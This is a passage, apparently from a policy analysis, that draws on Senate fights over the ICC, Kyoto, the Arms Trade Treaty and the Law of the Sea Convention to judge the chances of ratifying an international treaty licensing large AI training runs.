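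Party explains more of the vote. Every Democrat who voted supported the convention, the 2012 Republican platform opposed it by name, and 36 Republicans had already signed the letter against lame-duck treaties. Five Republican senators were known to be leaving the Senate within weeks, and three of them, Richard Lugar, Olympia Snowe and Scott Brown, voted yes. Only five of the other 41 Republicans who voted did the same. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that some senators feared their own party's primary voters.

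Organised groups stirred up much of that fear. The Home School Legal Defense Association told parents that the convention could let officials override their decisions about disabled children, and its members flooded Senate offices with calls. Disability organisations and veterans' groups supported the convention but had less influence in Republican primaries. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, publicly backed the convention in the spring and voted against it in December, although its text had not changed.

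Opponents probably drew their reasons from the sovereigntist argument, but they got most of their votes because of the party's position and the homeschoolers' campaign. Groves takes the failure of such treaties as a sign that the American people do not support them, which is an odd conclusion because most senators voted for this treaty.

### The pandemic agreement and the health regulations

Republican opposition has since moved to the WHO. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators wrote to President Biden urging him to reject a planned pandemic agreement and amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and handling outbreaks. They insisted that any pandemic agreement go to the Senate as a treaty.

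The regulations are a strong example for anyone worried about powers that grow. Under the WHO's constitution, an amendment binds every member that does not reject it before a deadline, and the Senate does not vote on it. The amendments that WHO members adopted in June 2024 created a new category of "pandemic emergency", above the existing international alert, and a committee to help countries carry out the rules.

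On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the United States rejected the amendments. They objected that the changes expanded the WHO's role in emergencies, used vague terms and had received too little public input. Their rejection also supports Hathaway's reply, because the country only had to give notice to avoid the new rules. But this required an administration that opposed the amendments and acted before the deadline. The previous administration had helped negotiate them and would probably have let the deadline pass.

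WHO members adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025 without American participation. One clause denies the organisation any power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans, but it did little to calm American opponents, much like the earlier conditions on the disability convention.

The National Security Strategy that the Trump administration published in December 2025 made the sovereigntist view official policy. It calls the nation-state the world's basic political unit and opposes the "sovereignty-sapping" incursions of the most intrusive transnational organisations. It also favours reforming such bodies to serve American interests, so it does not reject all of them. Spiro described this approach in 2000 as "international law a la carte".

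### The argument against a licensing treaty

The claim that only the Constitution and elections can authorise power over Americans is the weakest sovereigntist objection to a licensing treaty, because American officials and courts would enforce it. But if the statute required those officials to follow every refusal of a licence under the treaty, voters could punish only the person who signed the order, not the people who made the decision. This is Rabkin's objection to giving away the final say, and none of the replies fully answers it.

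The strongest sovereigntist objection is that the treaty's powers will grow. Supporters cannot honestly promise otherwise, because the computing threshold has to keep falling. Senators who consented to a treaty covering training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP might find it covering runs above 10²³ a few years later. Of the two MIRI drafts, the one by Scher and colleagues answers this objection better because it gives the United States a veto over lasting reductions in the threshold, which the book's version does not.

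A senator who expects China to cheat has a reason to reject the treaty, but also a reason to want inspectors with sweeping powers inside Chinese data centres. China would demand the same access to data centres in Texas. A treaty with stronger measures against cheating therefore gives more authority to officials whom Americans did not elect.

An easy exit, the usual remedy, would also be riskier here than in most treaties. If a country could leave at short notice, it could prepare a huge training run while still a member and start it soon after leaving. A long notice period would reduce that danger but would hold the United States to decisions it had come to reject. Negotiators could instead let the treaty's authority lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it. This would ease much of the worry about binding later governments, though opponents could then end that authority by winning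 a single renewal vote.

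## Three refusals: the International Criminal Court, Kyoto and the Arms Trade Treaty

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but it is not a party to any of them. The Senate never voted on whether to consent to any of the three. No president submitted the first two, and the Arms Trade Treaty was before the Foreign Relations Committee for more than two years until President Trump withdrew it. The two-thirds rule was an obstacle to all three, since no president ever had a realistic prospect of 67 votes, but the main objection to each treaty was different.

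### A court that can try citizens of countries that never joined

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Governments adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7. John Bellinger, who was the State Department's legal adviser under President George W. Bush, writes in *The ICC Has Real Flaws* (2026) that the United States voted no because the text did too little to protect American troops from politicised prosecutions.

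The American objection centres on Article 12 of the statute. The court may try citizens of member states, and it may try people of any nationality for crimes committed on a member's territory. Afghanistan joined in 2003, so the court could try an American interrogator who tortured a prisoner there. If he did the same in Iraq, which never joined, the court could not try him unless the UN Security Council referred the situation, and the United States can veto a referral.

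American negotiators wanted the Security Council to control which situations the court took up, which would have given the United States a veto over every case. The Rome conference instead let the court's prosecutor open an investigation without any government's permission. Judges must authorise any such investigation, and the prosecutor must stand aside if the suspect's own country is willing and able to deal with the case. Private groups send the prosecutor thousands of complaints, but none has ever led to an investigation, according to *The State Department's Campaign Against the ICC Rests on a Misunderstanding* (Just Security, 2026), an article by a supporter of the court.

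Marc Weller sets out the legal dispute in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026). International tribunals have traditionally judged a state's conduct only with that state's consent, and American officials think the same should hold for trials of a state's citizens. But any state may already try foreigners for crimes committed on its own soil, and for the gravest crimes it may try them wherever the crime took place. Weller argues that if each state can do this alone, a group of states should be able to pool this power and assign it to a court.

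The pooling argument works well for ordinary criminals but less well for soldiers and officials who were following orders, because their trial is partly a judgement on their government's policy, which the consent rule protects. Washington can also bargain with a foreign government that has arrested an American, whereas an independent prosecutor is not supposed to bargain.

The United States has not applied its objection consistently. In 2023 it welcomed the court's warrant for President Vladimir Putin of Russia, another country that never joined. The court's jurisdiction was based on Ukrainian territory, just as it would be based on Afghan territory in the interrogator's case.

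### Clinton's signature and Bolton's letter

President Clinton had the United States sign the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day a country could sign without also ratifying it (Human Rights Watch, 2000). He wanted to keep American influence over how the court developed. But he also wrote, in his *Statement on the Rome Treaty on the International Criminal Court* (2000), that the court should have jurisdiction over American personnel only if the United States ratified the treaty. He would not submit it to the Senate until other governments had met his concerns, and he advised his successor to wait too.

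The year before, *Toward an International Criminal Court?* (Slaughter, Roth and colleagues, 1999) had presented three speeches. Kenneth Roth's endorsed the court, John Bolton's rejected it, and Ruth Wedgwood's called for improving it. Clinton's statement was closest to Wedgwood's. He signed the Rome Statute and wanted the court to succeed, but he did not submit the treaty to the Senate.

Submitting the ICC treaty to the Senate would have achieved little. Jesse Helms, the Foreign Relations Committee chairman who had held up the nuclear test ban treaty, called Clinton's decision to sign the ICC treaty outrageous and promised that it would not stand (*Helms Opposes Clinton's Approval of the ICC Treaty*, 2001).

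Sixteen months later Bolton, by then an under secretary of state, wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. His letter, *International Criminal Court* (2002), said that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations arising from its signature. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave the administration's reasons the same day (Bradley, *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty*, 2002). He complained of weak checks on the prosecutor and judges, and of the Security Council's reduced role.

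The signature is still on the UN's list, with a footnote about the letter, though people often call this "unsigning". Bolton's letter ended a small legal duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the country makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law.

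Bush did not need the Senate's permission to renounce Clinton's signature by letter. A later president could presumably reverse that with another letter, but none has.

A US signature on a licensing treaty would be just as fragile. It might oblige the US government not to undermine the treaty before it entered into force, for example by helping a company rush through a very large training run. It would not require that company to apply for approval, and the next president could end even the government's limited obligation by sending a letter. Chinese negotiators know this history, so they would probably want the US to ratify the treaty before they let inspectors into Chinese data centres.

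### From immunity agreements to sanctions

Congress was more hostile to the court than Bush was. He signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act on 2 August 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). It restricted cooperation with the court and cut off military aid to many of its members. It also authorised the president to use all necessary and appropriate means to free an American in the court's custody, and critics nicknamed it the Hague Invasion Act.

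The Bush administration also pressed other governments to sign bilateral immunity agreements, promising not to hand Americans over to the court. Under Article 98 of the Rome Statute, the court may not ask a member to break certain agreements of this kind. The administration obtained more than a hundred, but some allies refused, and the threat to their aid hampered counterterrorism. Bellinger recalls that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy of threatening aid to "shooting ourselves in the foot". Bush waived restrictions on counterterrorism aid.

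In its second term, the Bush administration came to tolerate the court. In 2005 it let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur, Sudan, to the court, and it later offered to help the investigation. Because Washington could have vetoed the referral, it was using the court on roughly the terms its negotiators had sought in Rome.

In 2020, as Congress had feared, the court's judges allowed the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, to investigate possible war crimes in Afghanistan, including by Americans. President Trump responded with sanctions that June, and President Biden lifted them in April 2021. Bensouda's successor then gave the American part of the investigation a low priority to concentrate on the Taliban. The court has taken no public action involving the United States since.

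In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Israel is not a member, but the court counts the Palestinian territories as a member's territory. Trump, back in office, responded with *Executive Order 14203* (2025), which lets the government freeze the American assets of any foreigner who helps the court pursue a "protected person" and bar them from the country. The term covers all Americans and citizens of allies that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

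By October 2026 the administration had penalised more than a dozen of the court's judges and prosecutors, according to CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio started a campaign to dismantle what the State Department (2026) called the court's threat to American sovereignty, and his department considered urging members to leave and giving more scrutiny to aid recipients that stayed. In August Rubio imposed sanctions on the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, according to the State Department's *Advancing the United States' Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026). Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that on 9 October he announced sanctions on the whole institution, which gave American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it.

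Those sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. Washington wants the court to give up jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states. The court's 125 member states began their annual meeting on 30 November 2026 with no agreement in sight on reforms that might satisfy Washington, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Chad and Venezuela have announced since June that they will leave the court, The American Conservative reported.

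Bellinger, who thinks the court is seriously flawed, finds the timing puzzling because the court has no case against an American. Just Security agrees that no such case is pending but warns the court's supporters against dismissing distrust of it as Republican politics. In January 2025, 45 House Democrats voted with the Republicans for a bill requiring sanctions. The bill stalled in the Senate, where it received 54 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. Rubio himself co-sponsored a 2022 Senate resolution that endorsed the court and urged its members to seek an investigation of Russian war crimes.

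### Kyoto and the exemption for developing countries

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries. On average they had to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–12, and the American target was 7 per cent. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. Governments, including Clinton's, had agreed to that exemption in Berlin in 1995, reasoning that rich countries had caused most of the problem and were best able to start cutting emissions.

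The Senate objected before the protocol had a text. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the United States should not sign a climate agreement that failed either of two tests:

- If it set new limits for developed countries, it also had to set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period".
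- It must not "result in serious harm to the economy of the United States".

The resolution was not binding, but it showed Clinton's negotiators how many votes they lacked. Hagel told the Senate that the country loses credibility when an administration negotiates a treaty that has no hope of approval, according to the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997).

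Much of Hagel's speech concerned China. He predicted that it would overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, and it did around 2006. He also cited a draft report for the Department of Energy, which concluded that limits on six industries, including steel, aluminium and cement, would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, shared this worry with manufacturers and farmers, which made it easier for Democrats to vote yes. Hagel also doubted that global warming was a significant problem. Later evidence has strongly contradicted him, but neither test depended on that view.

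The 95 votes came from both opponents of any climate treaty and senators who wanted a better one. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who favoured action on climate change, voted for the resolution. Supporters like him could read it as an instruction to include China, since it called for scheduled commitments from developing countries but not for commitments equal to the American ones.

Clinton's negotiators accepted the protocol without such commitments, and the United States signed it in November 1998. The White House promised not to submit it to the Senate until key developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. China and India did not agree, so Clinton never submitted it. Congress also barred agencies from spending money to implement it before ratification.

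In March 2001 President Bush wrote to Hagel and three other Republican senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would seriously harm the American economy. These were essentially the two Byrd-Hagel tests, and he cited the 95 to 0 vote. The protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States. Bush never sent the UN a letter like Bolton's, so the American signature stands but has no practical effect.

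### The Byrd-Hagel tests and an AI treaty

Suppose a licensing treaty required approval for American training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP from 2028 but gave China until 2032, perhaps because Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips. If the treaty imposed nothing on China in the meantime, it would fail the test on developing countries. If both countries had to comply from 2028 but China's threshold was 10²⁶, the treaty might pass on a literal reading, because both would have scheduled commitments in the same period, but few senators would probably defend it on that ground.

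Both MIRI drafts avoid this by setting one threshold for everybody. But a common ceiling restricts the leading country more than the one behind, so opponents could still describe equal limits as a gift to China. They could also ask whether inspectors would see as much in China as in Texas.

The test on economic harm is vaguer. Senators in 1997 did not define "serious harm", and the Clinton administration had just given up on modelling the treaty's economic effects, which left critics' estimates unchallenged. An opponent of a licensing treaty could easily estimate large losses from delayed products and cancelled data centres. Supporters would reply that unrestrained AI might do far more damage, but the Byrd-Hagel test covers only the harm an agreement would cause.

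Senators have not always applied the test on developing countries strictly. Under the Kigali Amendment, American cuts in hydrofluorocarbons were due to start in 2019, while China had only to freeze its use of them in 2024. The Senate still consented to the amendment, but the cost was modest and American manufacturers supported it. That suggests senators can tolerate some favour to China when a treaty costs little, but a treaty that held back the country's leading AI companies would be expensive.

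An exemption for a rival would also do more damage in AI than in climate policy. American cuts under Kyoto would have slowed warming a little even as China's emissions grew. But if China could train models without limit, American restraint might achieve nothing, because one unrestrained developer could create the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. China might also gain a decisive lead. This makes Hagel's argument stronger against an unequal AI treaty than it was against Kyoto.

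### The Arms Trade Treaty and the fear of gun control

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons in eight categories, from battle tanks and warships to small arms. Each member must run an export control system. It must refuse a sale if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain war crimes, and it must assess the risk of serious human rights abuses before approving others. Each government makes these decisions itself, and the treaty's small secretariat in Geneva cannot refuse a licence. American law already required such controls.

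The Arms Trade Treaty has no rules on who may own a gun within a country. Its preamble reaffirms each state's right to control weapons "exclusively within its territory" under its own legal or constitutional system, and it acknowledges lawful ownership for sport and recreation. American negotiators had insisted on keeping domestic gun sales out of the treaty.

In 2006 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution that started work on the Arms Trade Treaty. The Obama administration dropped this opposition in 2009, on condition that negotiators decide by consensus, which gave Washington a veto. A conference in July 2012 ended without an agreed text after American diplomats asked for more time. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. The United States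 voted yes, and China and Russia abstained.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun-rights organisation, campaigned against the Arms Trade Treaty throughout. Its leader, Wayne LaPierre, told the 2012 conference that the treaty had to exclude all civilian firearms. The NRA's most specific complaint was that the treaty encourages importing countries to record the weapons that arrive and, where appropriate, their end users. It warned that these records could become an international register of Americans who own foreign-made guns.

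That fear had a slender basis in the text, which mentions end users but only encourages governments to record them. A 1986 law also forbids the federal government to set up a gun registry. Critics also pointed out that three-quarters of the members present could eventually amend the treaty. But an amendment would bind only the countries that accepted it, so the treaty granted much less future power than the Montreal Protocol did.

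Many senators openly opposed the Arms Trade Treaty well before the United States signed it. In July 2012, Jerry Moran, the Kansas Republican who changed his mind on the disability convention later that year, organised a letter in which 51 senators promised to oppose any treaty that restricted gun rights. In March 2013 the Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment by Jim Inhofe against joining the treaty, and eight Democrats voted with the Republicans. John Kerry, by then Secretary of State, signed the treaty anyway on 25 September 2013. Within three weeks, 50 senators, well over the 34 needed to block ratification, wrote to Obama that they would oppose it.

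Obama did not send the Arms Trade Treaty to the Senate, which took no action on it, until December 2016, a month after Trump's election. In April 2019, on stage at the NRA's annual convention, Trump signed a message asking the Senate to return the treaty. In July his administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party, much as Bolton had done over the ICC.

The Biden administration reviewed the decision but left the 2019 letter in place, and Trump has not changed course since. China joined the treaty in 2020, while Russia has stayed out. Groves argued in 2021 that the treaty's only real effect would be to make it harder for the United States to arm its allies. Although this objection was not what drew people to NRA rallies, it is more serious than the one about gun owners because the treaty does regulate exports.

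### What each refusal suggests about a licensing treaty

Other governments had made concessions to the United States in all three negotiations. The Rome Statute gives national courts the first chance to deal with a suspect, partly because American negotiators pushed for it. The Kyoto Protocol lets countries trade emission allowances, as the United States had demanded. The Arms Trade Treaty does not regulate domestic gun sales and places fewer controls on ammunition than on weapons. Governments negotiating an AI treaty may therefore withhold concessions until they see evidence that 67 senators would vote for it.

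| Treaty | Signed | Sent to the Senate | Main objection | Democrats who shared it in a vote in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 1998 | Never | A rival escapes the cost | Every Democrat who voted on Byrd-Hagel in 1997 |
| Rome Statute | 2000 | Never | Power over Americans without American consent | 45 in the House on the 2025 sanctions bill |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2013 | 2016 | Feared threat to gun ownership | 8 in the Senate on the 2013 budget amendment |

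The last column matters because supporters need one more Republican for every Democrat they lose. If eight Democrats voted no in 2027, supporters would need 19 of the 44 Republicans. An objection that united both parties, as the one to Kyoto did, would make 67 votes impossible.

The objection to the ICC would apply to a licensing treaty mainly if the United States refused to join. If it joined, it would have consented to the licensing body's power, and an American court would punish any executive who broke the rules. A treaty that let an international tribunal prosecute AI researchers would raise the same objection again, but none of the main proposals depends on such a tribunal.

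If the United States stayed out of the treaty while Britain, Japan and Norway joined, an American company that wanted to train a large model in a Norwegian data centre would still need the treaty body's approval. Norway would have the right to enforce this requirement, as it does its other laws. But the United States responded to the ICC's territorial jurisdiction with immunity agreements, cuts in aid and sanctions on judges, and it might well respond similarly if officials abroad blocked an American company.

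The strength of a similar objection to an AI treaty would depend on how many people thought the treaty affected them, as gun owners did with the Arms Trade Treaty. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers a small number of companies, which have plenty of money but few members to call Senate offices. A rule that made owners register every cluster of more than sixteen H100s would reach universities and start-ups, and many more people as chips became cheaper. Opponents could describe it as a register of computers. They already have a slogan in the "right to compute" law that Montana passed in 2025.

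An AI treaty's negotiators could answer Hagel's objection by holding China to the same limits on the same dates, and the objection to the ICC by limiting the treaty body's power to countries that consent. The gun owners' objection is harder to meet because the Arms Trade Treaty already contained the assurances they might have asked for. Supporters of a licensing treaty would do better to set the threshold too high to affect ordinary computer owners, but they cannot promise that it will stay there.

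## The Law of the Sea Convention and its international licensing body

The International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, is the closest precedent for the body that an AI licensing treaty would create. Companies from member countries need its permission to explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, and will need further permission to mine them commercially. The United States rejected the Authority's original design in 1982 and obtained most of the changes it wanted in 1994, but still has not joined.

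The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea established the Authority. Most of the convention concerns other matters, such as the width of territorial waters, the passage of warships and the ownership of fish and oil near a coast. Part XI deals with the seabed outside any country's jurisdiction, which the convention calls the Area. No state may claim sovereignty there, and the minerals are the "common heritage" of humankind. Every party to the convention automatically belongs to the Authority, which has 172 member states according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

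### How a company gets a contract

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wants to collect polymetallic nodules from the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. These lumps of rock contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A company can apply to the Authority only if a member state sponsors it and takes responsibility for supervising it. The Metals Company therefore works through a subsidiary in Nauru, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which the island's government sponsors.

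An application goes first to the Legal and Technical Commission, a group of 41 experts, and then to the Authority's council. Four of the council's 36 seats go to large consumers of the minerals, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining, four to exporting countries, six to developing countries with special interests, and 18 to countries chosen for geographical balance.

If the commission recommends an application, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of the four-member groups and a majority of the developing countries among the other 24 members. Two members of a four-member group can therefore prevent rejection. If the council does not decide by the deadline, normally sixty days, the application is approved. Under the Scher draft for AI, by contrast, a single inspector can hold up a mid-sized training run by declining to sign.

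NORI signed a fifteen-year exploration contract in July 2011. Contractors pay the Authority an application fee and an annual charge, and they will owe royalties once they mine commercially. The Authority is supposed to share that income among countries, with particular regard for poorer ones. It has none to share yet because it has not issued any contracts for commercial mining. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

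The council has not finished the rules for commercial mining. It must adopt them by consensus, so any member can hold them up. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the council two years to finish. The deadline passed in July 2023, and members were still negotiating in July 2026. By then, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause. The veto protects governments from rules they dislike, but it has also left companies waiting for the mining rules. An AI council that worked by consensus could find it just as hard to lower a computing threshold.

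### Reagan's objections and the 1994 agreement

President Reagan announced in January 1982 that most of the draft convention was acceptable but that Part XI was not. The text passed that April by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against it, and Reagan refused to sign it. In 1983 he said the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, as long as other countries did.

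After the Cold War, governments negotiated a second agreement that overrides much of Part XI. They adopted it in July 1994, four months before the convention entered into force.

| Reagan's objection to the 1982 text | What the 1994 agreement did |
|---|---|
| Companies had to sell mining technology to the Authority's own mining arm and to developing countries | Dropped the requirement |
| The Authority would limit production to protect mining on land | Dropped the limits |
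| Member states had to finance the Authority's mining arm | Ended the duty, and told the mining arm to start through joint ventures |
| The United States had no assured seat on the council | Reserved one for it |
| A later conference could change the system and bind the United States without the Senate's consent | Cancelled the conference's power to do so |
| Revenue could go to national liberation movements | Gave the United States the means to block such payments from its council seat |

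The 1994 agreement reserves a seat among the large consumers for the United States, which it identifies only as the state that had the world's largest economy when the convention entered into force. From that seat the United States could block any decision that needs consensus, including mining rules, the sharing of revenue and amendments to Part XI. On most other questions it would need two of the other three consumers to help it block a decision. To save an application the commission had recommended from rejection, it would need only one of them.

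The Senate's control over treaty changes still has a small gap. An amendment on seabed mining binds every member once the council and the Authority's assembly approve it and three-quarters of the members ratify it. An American delegate who failed to object in Kingston could therefore commit the country to new rules without a Senate vote, unless the Senate had made its consent to the convention conditional on voting on such amendments itself.

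### Two committee votes and 34 senators

The United States signed the 1994 agreement under President Clinton, who sent it to the Senate with the convention that October. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee three months later, blocked both until he gave up the post in 2001.

The committee approved the convention by 19 to 0 in February 2004 under Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, but the Republican majority leader, Bill Frist, did not bring it to the floor. President George W. Bush urged senators to approve it in May 2007. The committee approved it again that October by 17 to 4, with only Republicans opposed, but the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, did not schedule a floor vote.

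John Kerry, the committee's next chairman, tried again in 2012. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Navy and several other four-star officers testified in favour. So did the leaders of the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Petroleum Institute. But by 16 July, 34 Republican senators had declared their opposition, exactly enough to block the convention in a full Senate. Most had signed a letter that Jim DeMint of South Carolina organised. The last two, Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, wrote in a separate letter that they did not expect the Authority and international tribunals to serve American interests better than negotiation would. Kerry never held a vote, and the convention is still before the committee.

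The Navy wanted the convention to give it a firm legal basis for sailing through straits and near other countries' coasts. But American warships were already doing so under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider themselves bound. Navy officers could warn that custom might change, but senators could see little that the country had lost by staying out of the convention.

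Industry broadly supported the convention, but few companies had much at stake in the near future. Nobody was mining the deep seabed, and most oil companies were a long way from drilling more than 200 nautical miles from shore. By contrast, the chemical manufacturers who later backed the Kigali Amendment had products to sell immediately. Republican politics also made a yes vote risky. Lugar, the convention's leading Republican supporter, had lost his primary in May 2012, though mostly for other reasons, and the press was discussing both Portman and Ayotte as possible running mates for Mitt Romney.

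### Royalties, courts and precedent

Besides objecting generally to unelected international officials, opponents had specific complaints, of which royalties were the easiest to explain to voters. A country must pay the Authority a share of the value of the oil, gas and minerals it extracts from its own continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, in addition to any charges on mining in the Area. It pays nothing for a site's first five years of production and 1 per cent in the sixth, and the rate then rises by one percentage point a year to 7 per cent. For a field producing $1 billion of oil a year, it would pay $10 million in the sixth year and $70 million a year from the twelfth. Opponents called this a UN tax whose proceeds might reach hostile or corrupt governments.

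Supporters replied that oil companies accepted the payments because they wanted undisputed title to distant fields. The United States could also use its council seat to block any plan for distributing the money. Blocking a plan would keep the money from an enemy but would not return it to the US Treasury.

Lawyers worried more about binding dispute settlement. Members must accept a court or arbitration panel for many kinds of dispute, and opponents predicted lawsuits over American pollution and greenhouse gases. The convention also forbids reservations except where it expressly permits them, so the Senate loses one of its usual remedies. Supporters pointed out that countries may exclude military activities from binding settlement, and the committee's resolutions did so. The 2007 resolution added that American courts would enforce decisions about seabed mining only under procedures set by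 Congress. The prediction about greenhouse gases looks more plausible now than it did in 2012, because in May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, which members must act to reduce. That opinion is not binding, but a government could rely on it when bringing a case under the convention's binding procedures.

Opponents also feared that the Authority would become a model for international control of other resources, such as minerals in outer space. Supporters answered that its powers cover only seabed minerals. An international licensing body for AI would be an example of what opponents feared.

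### The 2025 order and the Authority's response

The United States has its own law for mining in the Area, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress meant as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. It requires American companies to get a licence to explore and a permit to mine, both from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* lists two exploration licences, which date from 1984 and now belong to Lockheed Martin. As of July 2026, NOAA had issued no permit for commercial mining.

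President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up both kinds of approval on 24 April 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) presents seabed minerals as a way to reduce dependence on foreign adversaries and counter China's influence. In the order, Trump also asks officials whether sharing the benefits of mining through an international mechanism would be feasible. This request is surprising because his administration is so opposed to international levies.

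Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit. In *Statement on the US Executive Order*, the Authority's secretary-general, Reis de Carvalho (2025), replied that no state may mine the Area on its own, whether or not it has joined the convention. She added that members must not recognise anyone's rights to minerals mined outside the system. Most countries where the company could process or sell its metals are members, so the threat of non-recognition may matter more than the legal argument.

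The legal argument is unsettled. The United States has long maintained that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, and a state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can avoid being bound by it. But the United States signed the 1994 agreement and took part in the Authority's work as an observer for three decades, which weakens any claim to have objected consistently. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law obliges the United States to assess and prevent pollution from mining it licenses, whoever owns the nodules.

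The Authority cannot punish the United States, so it has put pressure on The Metals Company's other subsidiaries. In July 2025 the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their contracts, and the commission later singled out NORI and a sister company in Tonga. According to Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, the area for which The Metals Company wants American approval overlaps substantially with theirs.

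Both companies sued the Authority in June 2026, the first such cases in the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July the chamber refused to suspend the inquiry but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). The council then extended NORI's contract for five years. The inquiry will continue into the next session, and the extension does not protect NORI from the inquiry's findings (International Seabed Authority, *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair*, 2026).

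NOAA announced in August 2026 that the American application contained all the required information (NOAA, *Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026). On 30 September, conservation groups sued the agency for certifying an exploration application from The Metals Company, complaining that the agency had withheld the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

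### Minerals outside any country, data centres inside one

The seabed system shows that an international body can license private companies through their governments. Experts review each application, and a council decides. A frontier developer in California could apply for a license in much the same way, with the United States as its sponsor.

Companies can also bring disputes with the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. If the AI body refused the Californian developer a licence without giving reasons, a similar chamber could order it to give them. The Seabed Disputes Chamber may not replace the Authority's judgement with its own, however, so a chamber with the same limits could give the developer a fair hearing but not a licence. This would meet part of the complaint that international officials answer to nobody, but not Rabkin's objection to giving away the final say.

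The comparison is weakest on territory. The Authority controls a seabed that no country owns. The United States needs nobody's permission to mine in its own waters, and would need none if it joined the convention. In November 2026 it awarded its first deep-sea mining leases, off American Samoa, without the Authority's involvement and days after a court had ruled against the process, according to Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026). A data centre in Texas is also under US jurisdiction, but the licensing treaty would put it under international control. Thirty-four senators would not accept a much smaller concession, over minerals that no American company was mining, even though the United States would have had a reserved seat and several vetoes.

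Governments created the Authority so that mining could go ahead under agreed rules, and its voting system favours applicants, whereas an AI body would exist largely to stop dangerous projects. An AI body that approved training runs by default would be easier to defend in the Senate but would protect less well against a reckless developer, American or Chinese.

The United States would have more to lose by staying out of an AI treaty than it has by staying out of the Law of the Sea Convention. It has enjoyed most of the convention's benefits without joining, because other countries respect its navigation rights as a matter of custom. No custom limits how large a model China may train. If Beijing would accept limits only in return for American ones, the United States could not get the main benefit of an AI treaty, limits on China, without joining. Supporters of the convention never had an argument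 that strong, although it would persuade only senators who thought Chinese AI dangerous enough to justify limits on American AI.

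## Inspection treaties the Senate accepted, and the conditions it set

Foreign inspectors have worked at private American plants since 1988, when the Senate consented to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Under the treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket-motor factory owned by the defence contractor Hercules in Magna, Utah, around the clock. Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia.

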